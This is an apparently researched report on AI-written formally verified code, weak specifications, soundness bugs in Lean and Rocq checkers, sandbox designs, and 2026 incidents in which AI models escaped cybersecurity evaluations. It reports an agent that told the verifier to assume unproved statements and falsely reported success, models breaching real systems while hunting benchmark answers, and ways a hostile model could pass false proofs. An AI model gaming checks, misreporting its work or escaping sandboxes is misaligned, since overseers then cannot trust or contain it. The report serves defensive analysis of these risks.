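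Requiring a named specification did not guarantee a good one. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline of seven agents that rejects any component not tied to a named specification, and tested it on two sets of exercises in Rust. In the first set, 1,080 programs passed full verification, but 124 of them (11.48 per cent) failed hidden tests. In the second, 1,545 passed full verification and 229 of those (14.82 per cent) failed the tests. A weak specification could explain any of these failures, but so could an error in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

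They also applied stricter checks to 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests in the second set. These checks included turning each promise into a small program and testing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the verified programs passed.

### Security software written by agents

Those exercises were short and gave the models little reason to write specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a more demanding project at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote cryptographic algorithms, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. The code is about 77,700 lines long, including a small human-written component, and the verifier proved all 49,280 *proof obligations*, another name for verification conditions.

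What the proofs established varied a good deal. For some simpler algorithms, such as the AES cipher, the agents proved that the code computes the right function. For the post-quantum algorithms and most of the protocol code, they proved only that nothing overflows, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it. Two defects got through:

- FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof obligation, and also the official test values for that size. The test values for larger sizes exposed the mistake.
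- SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, derives its encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The initial handshake still worked, because it did not depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation by other people.

No proof obligation covered the order of the hashed values, so the verifier had nothing to reject. Testing the agent's client against a server with the same key-derivation code would not have revealed the mistake either, because both ends would have computed the same wrong keys. Philipp warns more generally that an agent that writes both code and tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

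Human experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen vulnerabilities in six cryptographic projects from CE Labs, a developer of verified software. They include wrong formal specifications, false proofs and bugs in unverified code around the verified part. The count comes from a critic of CE Labs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, uses the title phrase for the general problem of verification that takes place but covers less than it appears to.

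### Mistakes, shortcuts and deception

The swapped SSH values and the FrodoKEM error look like ordinary mistakes, and the missing `ensures` clauses followed from the prompt. But in one episode in Philipp's project, the agent could not prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, ML-KEM, so it inserted a command that tells the verifier to assume a statement without proof. It then reported success. Philipp noticed and prohibited this use of the command. The agent then marked many sections of code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, for instance in code that handles network connections, so Philipp had to review them by hand instead of banning them all.

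The agent cheated on a check and gave a false report, but Philipp does not say that it was hiding anything harmful. It appears to have been trying to finish the task. Tolmach and Klaus write that an agent rewarded in training for completed proofs can find it easier to weaken the statement it has to prove than to fix the program.

None of these studies reports a model writing a weak specification to get harmful code accepted, but they are a poor guide to how likely that is. The tasks were harmless and were not designed to provoke sabotage. Sabotage would also have been hard to recognise, because a clause that a model left out on purpose looks the same as one it forgot.

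The other safeguards work better against honest mistakes than against sabotage. Nobody chooses where an honest mistake falls, so ordinary use has a fair chance of exposing it, as the first encrypted message did in SSH. But a saboteur can choose a fault that ordinary use will never trigger. Tests of the login routine would pass unless somebody happened to type the secret password.

### Ways to get a better specification

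The simplest remedy is for the consumer, or somebody the consumer trusts, to fix the policy in advance, as in the original proof-carrying code. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named authority publish the rules, such as those for calculating a tax, and that an AI system return each answer with a proof that the answer follows the rules. This stops the model from choosing an easy property to prove. But the proposal does not address whether the published rules are correct, and an error in them would affect every answer.

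A fixed policy also blocks only what its author thought of. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a handwritten policy for an AI agent that works with files. Before each action, a checker built on Lean determined whether it met the policy's conditions. The checker blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28 per cent for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked none of the harmless deletions and similar actions. It fell well short of the 95 per cent target because some attacks broke no condition in the policy. The policy's author could see from the log which conditions were missing and add them.

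In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) attach the policy to dangerous operations instead of to whole programs. Their prototype, PC³ (for "proof-carrying code completions"), lets a model's code reach the file system only through a short list of functions. Each function has preconditions, and the model must prove that they hold at every call. The user picks safety properties from a menu and does not have to write any logic.

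In a test of PC³, GPT-4 had to write a method that adds a file name to the path of a documents folder. Its ordinary Python version accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder to a system file. Under PC³, the function that joins paths required proof that the name contained no such pattern, and GPT-4 produced a version that Dafny accepted on the first attempt. That version required its caller to prove the same thing instead of checking the name itself. The proof is valid, but it leaves the check to the caller, and if unverified code passes in a name that a stranger typed, nobody has checked it.

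Kamran and colleagues also tested for contradictory preconditions, the fault in the 3^*x* = 5 example. They added an always-false statement to the method. Dafny would accept it only if the preconditions were impossible to meet, so that no run could reach the statement. This test takes little effort and detects one kind of vacuous certificate. People still supplied the preconditions, because the prototype could not yet generate them from the chosen properties.

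The method would suit the login routine well, because the company could make "open a session" the only way into the server and require proof that the typed password matches the stored one. The model could not supply that proof for the secret password. But the company has to know which operations are dangerous. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work by Julien Vanegue, who showed that a program with a valid safety proof can still have unwanted side effects that the specification does not describe.

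When nobody has written a policy, developers can derive part of one from existing software. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from fuzz tests, which mostly ruled out crashes. Li and colleagues wanted fuller specifications for functions in 108 open-source libraries, so they had an AI agent check each specification in three ways. The first check ran the original library on test inputs and required the specification to accept all its answers. The second altered the library to make it behave wrongly and tested whether the specification rejected the new answers. In the third, a language model looked for trivial or irrelevant statements.

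The finished specifications rejected 98.6 per cent of the altered programs. The specification "at least 0" would do badly on this test, because it would accept a maximum function altered to return the minimum of a list of positive numbers. But a specification with an exception for one secret password would pass unless that password was among the test inputs, because the altered programs ran on the same inputs as the original.

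Human reviewers can catch such an exception, but they need to be sure that they are reading the specification the proof is about. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), researchers checked by hand whether models had weakened, strengthened or otherwise changed the conditions they received. A consumer who already has the specification can avoid this work by discarding the model's copy and checking the proof against the original, as Necula and Lee's kernel did.

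Handing the review to another model is cheaper but less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Rust programs in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their English documents, so that a swapped value in SSH would cause a proof to fail. This would help with protocols and file formats, but few companies have a published standard for their own programs.

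### Can anyone specify harm?

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems in general, which would require far broader specifications than a login routine does. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. AI systems could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people would control the specification. The scheme is appealing because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives, since even a highly intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem.

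They also argue that proof is the only safe course. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This argument applies only to properties that somebody has written down. A proof of memory safety rules out every memory error, but it doesn't rule out the secret password.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a broader framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules for a few easily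 stated properties are at level 3.

They acknowledge that the higher levels are hard. "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match people's judgement in normal conditions but fail once a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They suggest starting with tasks that need no definition of harm, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro use the same example and call its specification "quite easy" to write.

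In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Their proof did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

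In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues that adding a world model and a specification doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Defenders reply that the critics attack too strong a version of the proposal. Martinez Suñe points out that the framework does not require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that the example Dalrymple and colleagues gave was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, not a proof that arbitrary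 DNA is harmless, and that this guarantee requires a list of sequences rather than a simulated body. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones, and Tegmark and Omohundro did make a broader claim when they wrote of designs "provably safe for humans".

The two sides are closer on software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, one person dismisses the idea of verifying non-trivial safety properties as "risible", while another thinks software security is a part of the plan worth keeping. A login routine is a good candidate for verification because the typed password, the stored password and the decision are all inside the computer. But a routine proven to admit only people with valid credentials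 will also admit a thief who has stolen some. To exclude the thief, the specification would have to distinguish the account's owner from anyone else who knows the password.

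## Checkers and sandboxes against a capable AI attacker, 2025 to 2026

Many engineers think that once the consumer has written a good specification, it doesn't matter whether the AI model supplying the code and the proof may be hostile. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that models can safely "hallucinate nonsense" in their proofs because the checker will reject anything invalid and make them try again. Kleppmann wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to get a bad proof past the checker because it is small and itself verified.

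*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, an agent that proposes proof steps and relies on Rocq's trusted kernel to check the finished proof. In one example, 48 of the agent's 59 attempted steps failed, but it still completed the proof in under three minutes, and the failed steps did not compromise the proof.

This is good evidence that a checker can catch an agent's mistakes. A hostile agent would instead look for a false proof that the checker accepts, and in 2026 people using AI found several such proofs.

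### Proofs that run code

In Necula and Lee's design, the proof was data that the consumer's checker read but never ran. A Lean proof usually arrives as source code, which can contain extensions to the Lean language. Building the file runs those extensions, so the author of an untrusted proof can run code on the consumer's machine before the kernel checks the proof. That code could change what the theorem statement means or tamper with Lean itself.

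Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they class AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. They describe four checks, from the weakest to the strictest:

| Check | What it adds | What the consumer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof | Imported files, and any axioms they declare |
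| List of axioms | Finds gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| lean4checker | Puts the stored proofs through the kernel again | That no hostile code corrupted those files or the machine |
| Comparator | Isolates the build and compares the theorem with the consumer's own copy | The kernel, the sandbox, Comparator and the consumer's copy |

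A consumer needs to check which axioms a proof uses, because a producer can declare a false axiom and prove anything from it. Lean's logic needs only three standard axioms, so the consumer can reject a proof that uses any other. The consumer has to list the permitted axioms by their exact names. The documentation for Axiom's proof-checking service, *verify_proof*, warns against permitting axioms by a name pattern when the code is untrusted, because an adversary can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

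Rute (2025) proposed a tool much like Comparator in a discussion among Lean users. It would compare each candidate proof with a reference copy of the theorem, and would not rely on Lean's own command for listing axioms, which is interface code that may have bugs. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents the tool that Lean's developers later built for competitions between AI systems. It works roughly as follows:

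1. Comparator builds the producer's file in a sandbox.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data.
3. Comparator checks that every definition the theorem's statement depends on matches the consumer's copy.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the consumer permits.
5. It replays the proof in Lean's kernel and, if the consumer wishes, in a second checker called nanoda.

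Comparator would therefore reject a packet filter if its producer had defined the memory the filter is "entitled" to write to as the whole kernel. The editor would still show its tick marks, because the altered theorem is true, but the producer's definition would not match the consumer's.

Comparator cannot protect a consumer who leaves an important definition to the producer. Its documentation gives the example of asking for a statement that is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The consumer wants the answer "true" or "false", but the producer can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The developers say that a reviewer, possibly a human, must always check such solutions.

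### False proofs in Lean and Rocq

On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a hostile file prove "False", which is never true, and from that any other theorem. But the attack worked only if the file's code ran in the same process as the kernel, where that code already had simpler ways to cheat. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect Comparator.

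Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more serious example, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, which also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes a postmortem by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

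Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could let a false proof pass Comparator and advises anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

The notes for the next release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without a second checker. That release still had another soundness bug, a faulty cache that could make the kernel treat two different expressions as equal. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains that replaying the exported proof in an affected kernel repeated the error, but checkers that worked out the same information independently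 rejected the proof.

Rocq had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to prove False that had no fix when the entry was published. Red Hat Bugzilla describes another, which first appeared in Coq 8.20 and remained until Rocq 9.2.0. In both cases, Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reported nothing wrong, because the false proofs exploited the kernel and needed no axioms. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that researchers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

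Lean can also display a false result as proved even when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's tick marks beside it. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

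### How well a second checker helps

Lean can export a proof as data, so anyone can write another checker for it. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests these checkers, listed 36 checker versions, including ones in COBOL and TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs, and nine accepted at least one. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97. But some of these proofs test for flaws that people had already found and repaired, so the result does not show how the kernel would fare against a new one.

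A second check can be quick. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of calculated processor time to check mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library. The fastest checker in the test took about one minute and also rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

The second checker's origin matters. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Both had the Collatz bug, so running both would have repeated the same mistake while appearing to provide two independent checks.

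Proving a checker correct gives more assurance than testing it. An attacker can no longer count on an ordinary programming error in a verified checker, although its specification can still contain a mistake. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura said that two of Lean's checkers are verified and a third will be soon.

### Why an attacker's skill matters

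Appel's group estimated that even the very small checker it built in 2003 might contain a bug. A single soundness bug can be enough to certify any program, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it until the consumer installs a fix. One bug may have seemed tolerable when finding it could take an expert months.

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a bug, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 1 per cent for ten attempts, 63 per cent for a thousand and more than 99 per cent for five thousand. The attacker can make these attempts on a private copy of the checker, so the consumer never sees the failures. AutoRocq's cycle of trying, failing and correcting would work as well for this search as it does for honest proving.

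If the checker has no such bug, the chance is zero no matter how many times the attacker tries. Removing the last bug therefore matters much more against an AI model than against a person who gives up after ten tries.

Current models can clearly help with this work. People used them to find the kernel bug of July 22 and the string flaw, and to produce the Collatz proof. AI agents had done similar work on a compiler when they searched Wasmtime for vulnerabilities. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the reports about Lean and nanoda might have come so close together because models had become strong enough to find the Collatz bug.

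Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages over attackers. They can repair a checker once for all its users and turn each false proof into a permanent test. But the repair has to reach the consumer. Kumar's proof got past a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, records a $256 bet between Max, who works in computer security and formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean extensions. Max bets that within a year an AI-written proof will pass Comparator and mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. It could do so through a flaw in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement.

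Max's main reason is that training can teach a model to exploit Lean if the model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof. Max adds that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether people found them all deliberately or whether some turned up when a model cheated during training.

Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people will notice quickly. Lean users can examine an exported proof with many tools, without running its author's code. A trick that works on the kernel tends to look wrong in other tools. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

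That argument is strongest for famous problems. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts who suspect a mistake from the start. Few people would examine a proof that a new version of an image library never crashes, especially if the proof were 600,000 lines long and the library appeared to work. Even if Thomas wins the bet, ordinary software certificates will not have received the same scrutiny.

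### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a correct checker leaves an attacker some freedom. A "weird machine" is an unintended computer that an attacker assembles from a system's own behaviour. In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) argued that proof-carrying code can contain weird machines because a proof establishes certain properties of a program without fixing everything it does.

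One source of freedom is what Vanegue called *proof aliasing*. Let SP(Π) mean that program Π satisfies a given safety predicate. Programs Π and Π′ are aliases if

SP(Π) ⇔ SP(Π′)

so that a consumer who relies only on the predicate cannot tell them apart. Necula and Lee's table-entry routine and the altered version that adds 2 instead of 1 are aliases in this sense.

In Vanegue's ideal system, each proof would fit only one program. But two programs that behaved identically would then need different proofs, and a harmless optimisation would invalidate the existing proof. To prevent extra computation, Vanegue suggested a logic that counts how often a program uses each register or memory cell, but nobody had built a complete system of that kind.

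The other source is a difference between the real machine and the proof's model of it. For example, an exception might stop a block of instructions halfway in a way the model does not allow for, and the program could then reach a state that the proof does not cover. Spectre exploited a difference of this kind four years later.

Vanegue's paper sometimes suggests that a proved program could execute instructions its proof had missed. This cannot happen on Necula and Lee's abstract machine, because their theorem covers every instruction the program reaches. An attacker would have to exploit an error in the model or take a harmful action that the policy permits. Vanegue's paper offers a theoretical framework and no working attack, so it identifies where attacks might be possible but does not show how common they are.

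Vanegue recommended combining proofs with cryptographic signatures. Signatures keep an outsider from substituting an alias but do not restrain a hostile producer. A consumer facing a hostile producer needs to limit what the program can do after the proof has passed.

### Sandboxes for AI-written code

Companies that run AI-written code commonly use one of three kinds of sandbox, each of which relies on different software.

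| Sandbox | How it confines the program | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | The program has its own memory and only the functions the host supplies | Validator, compiler, runtime and those functions |
| Container with a filtered kernel interface | The program sees selected files and may make only certain requests to the host's kernel | The filter, and the kernel code behind each permitted request |
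| Small virtual machine | The program runs on a separate kernel with simulated hardware | The processor's isolation features, the simulated devices and the *hypervisor*, the program that manages virtual machines |

WebAssembly has the narrowest interface, but compiler bugs have repeatedly let valid modules escape. A container can run ordinary Linux programs without recompiling them. It starts quickly because it shares the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can break the isolation.

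Chrome filters access to the kernel from the processes that display web pages, but making the filter narrow enough is hard. In 2025 a Google researcher found a bug in a little-used Linux feature for sending urgent data between programs. Chrome did not use the feature, but its sandbox allowed access to it, according to Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025). An attacker who had taken over a process that displays web pages could therefore have used the bug to attack the kernel. Chrome now blocks the feature.

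In April 2026 the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw that let any local user become administrator on Linux kernels from the previous nine years. Voss describes the complete exploit, about 732 bytes of Python, in *Nine Years in the Page Cache*. A flaw like this puts a container at risk if the container's filter permits the requests the exploit needs.

A virtual machine adds another barrier. If the program takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine, it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor to reach the host. Amazon's Firecracker simulates only a few devices to reduce the code exposed to attack. Google's gVisor adds some isolation without a full virtual machine by handling most of a program's kernel requests in a separate process, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel.

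Comparator's sandbox is meant to protect the result of the check. While building an untrusted proof, it lets the producer's code read the entire file system but write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. Because of that read access, it would protect passwords stored on the same machine poorly unless something else prevented the code from sending them out. According to the documentation, users should also add a setting that guards against a known flaw in the sandbox tool until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

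### How models got out of their tests

The best-known escapes of 2026 happened during tests of how well AI models could attack computers. In one test, OpenAI ran its models with reduced safety refusals on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The sandbox's only permitted network connection was to an internal server that stored copies of open-source packages. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) describes how a model found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to move further into the network.

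The models then used exposed credentials and other unknown flaws to reach the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the benchmark's answers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, and that nobody found tampering with Hugging Face's public models or datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

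Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had left them connected, so they did not have to break through anything to reach the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

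In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which used AI agents to review 141,000 transcripts. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases. Anthropic has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of failure on August 4. During the institute's own test, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

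Of these six cases, four began with a configuration error, one with deliberately granted access, and one with a flaw in software the model was allowed to reach. A better proof checker would not have prevented any of them, and even a perfect virtual machine would not have prevented the five in which the internet connection was already open. Similarly, most of the Java exploits used the trusted library rather than attacking the verifier.

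Six cases from three organisations are too few to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. All six came from tests in which models were asked to attack computers, usually with safeguards removed, and other companies have also had incidents. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate either, because the model probably had no opportunity to escape in most of those transcripts.

The comparison with checker bugs is also uneven. Researchers found the Lean and Rocq bugs by looking for them, and there is no public report of anyone using one to get harmful software accepted. Few consumers yet rely on a proof when deciding whether to run software, so an attacker would have had little to gain. If more did, a kernel bug would threaten all of them at once. A configuration error usually affects one installation, but people can repeat it with each new one.

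### When layers fail together

Layers of defense help when each can stop an attack that gets past another. A consumer might check a program's proof and then run the program in a virtual machine with no network connection. If the checker accepts a false proof, the virtual machine still contains the program. If the virtual machine has a flaw that can be exploited only by corrupting memory, a valid proof of memory safety may prevent the attack.

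An attacker can get a false proof past two checkers if each has some flaw the attacker can find. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and the older version of nanoda both did. The flaws did not have to be the same, because one proof could exploit both. Error rates on randomly faulty proofs don't measure this risk, because an attacker doesn't submit random proofs. If each checker accepts one in a thousand randomly faulty proofs, multiplying the rates gives one in a million, but that is not the attacker's chance of success.

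Even so, the second checker made the attack harder. The Collatz proof needed two separate bugs, and updating nanoda was enough to stop it. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

Other layers share a dependency that is less obvious than common code. Two containers on one machine depend on the same kernel, so Copy Fail could defeat both. Two proof checkers given the same weak specification will both accept a useless proof. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model it was in a simulation gave no protection once the network settings were wrong. It may have made things worse, because Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

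Doing things in the wrong order can also defeat several layers at once. Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has already built the untrusted proof outside the sandbox on the same machine. If an engineer first opens the file in an editor, its code may run with the engineer's permissions and alter the consumer's copy of the theorem. Comparator would then build the proof in isolation, find that its statement matches the altered copy, and pass a valid proof of the attacker's theorem to both kernels.
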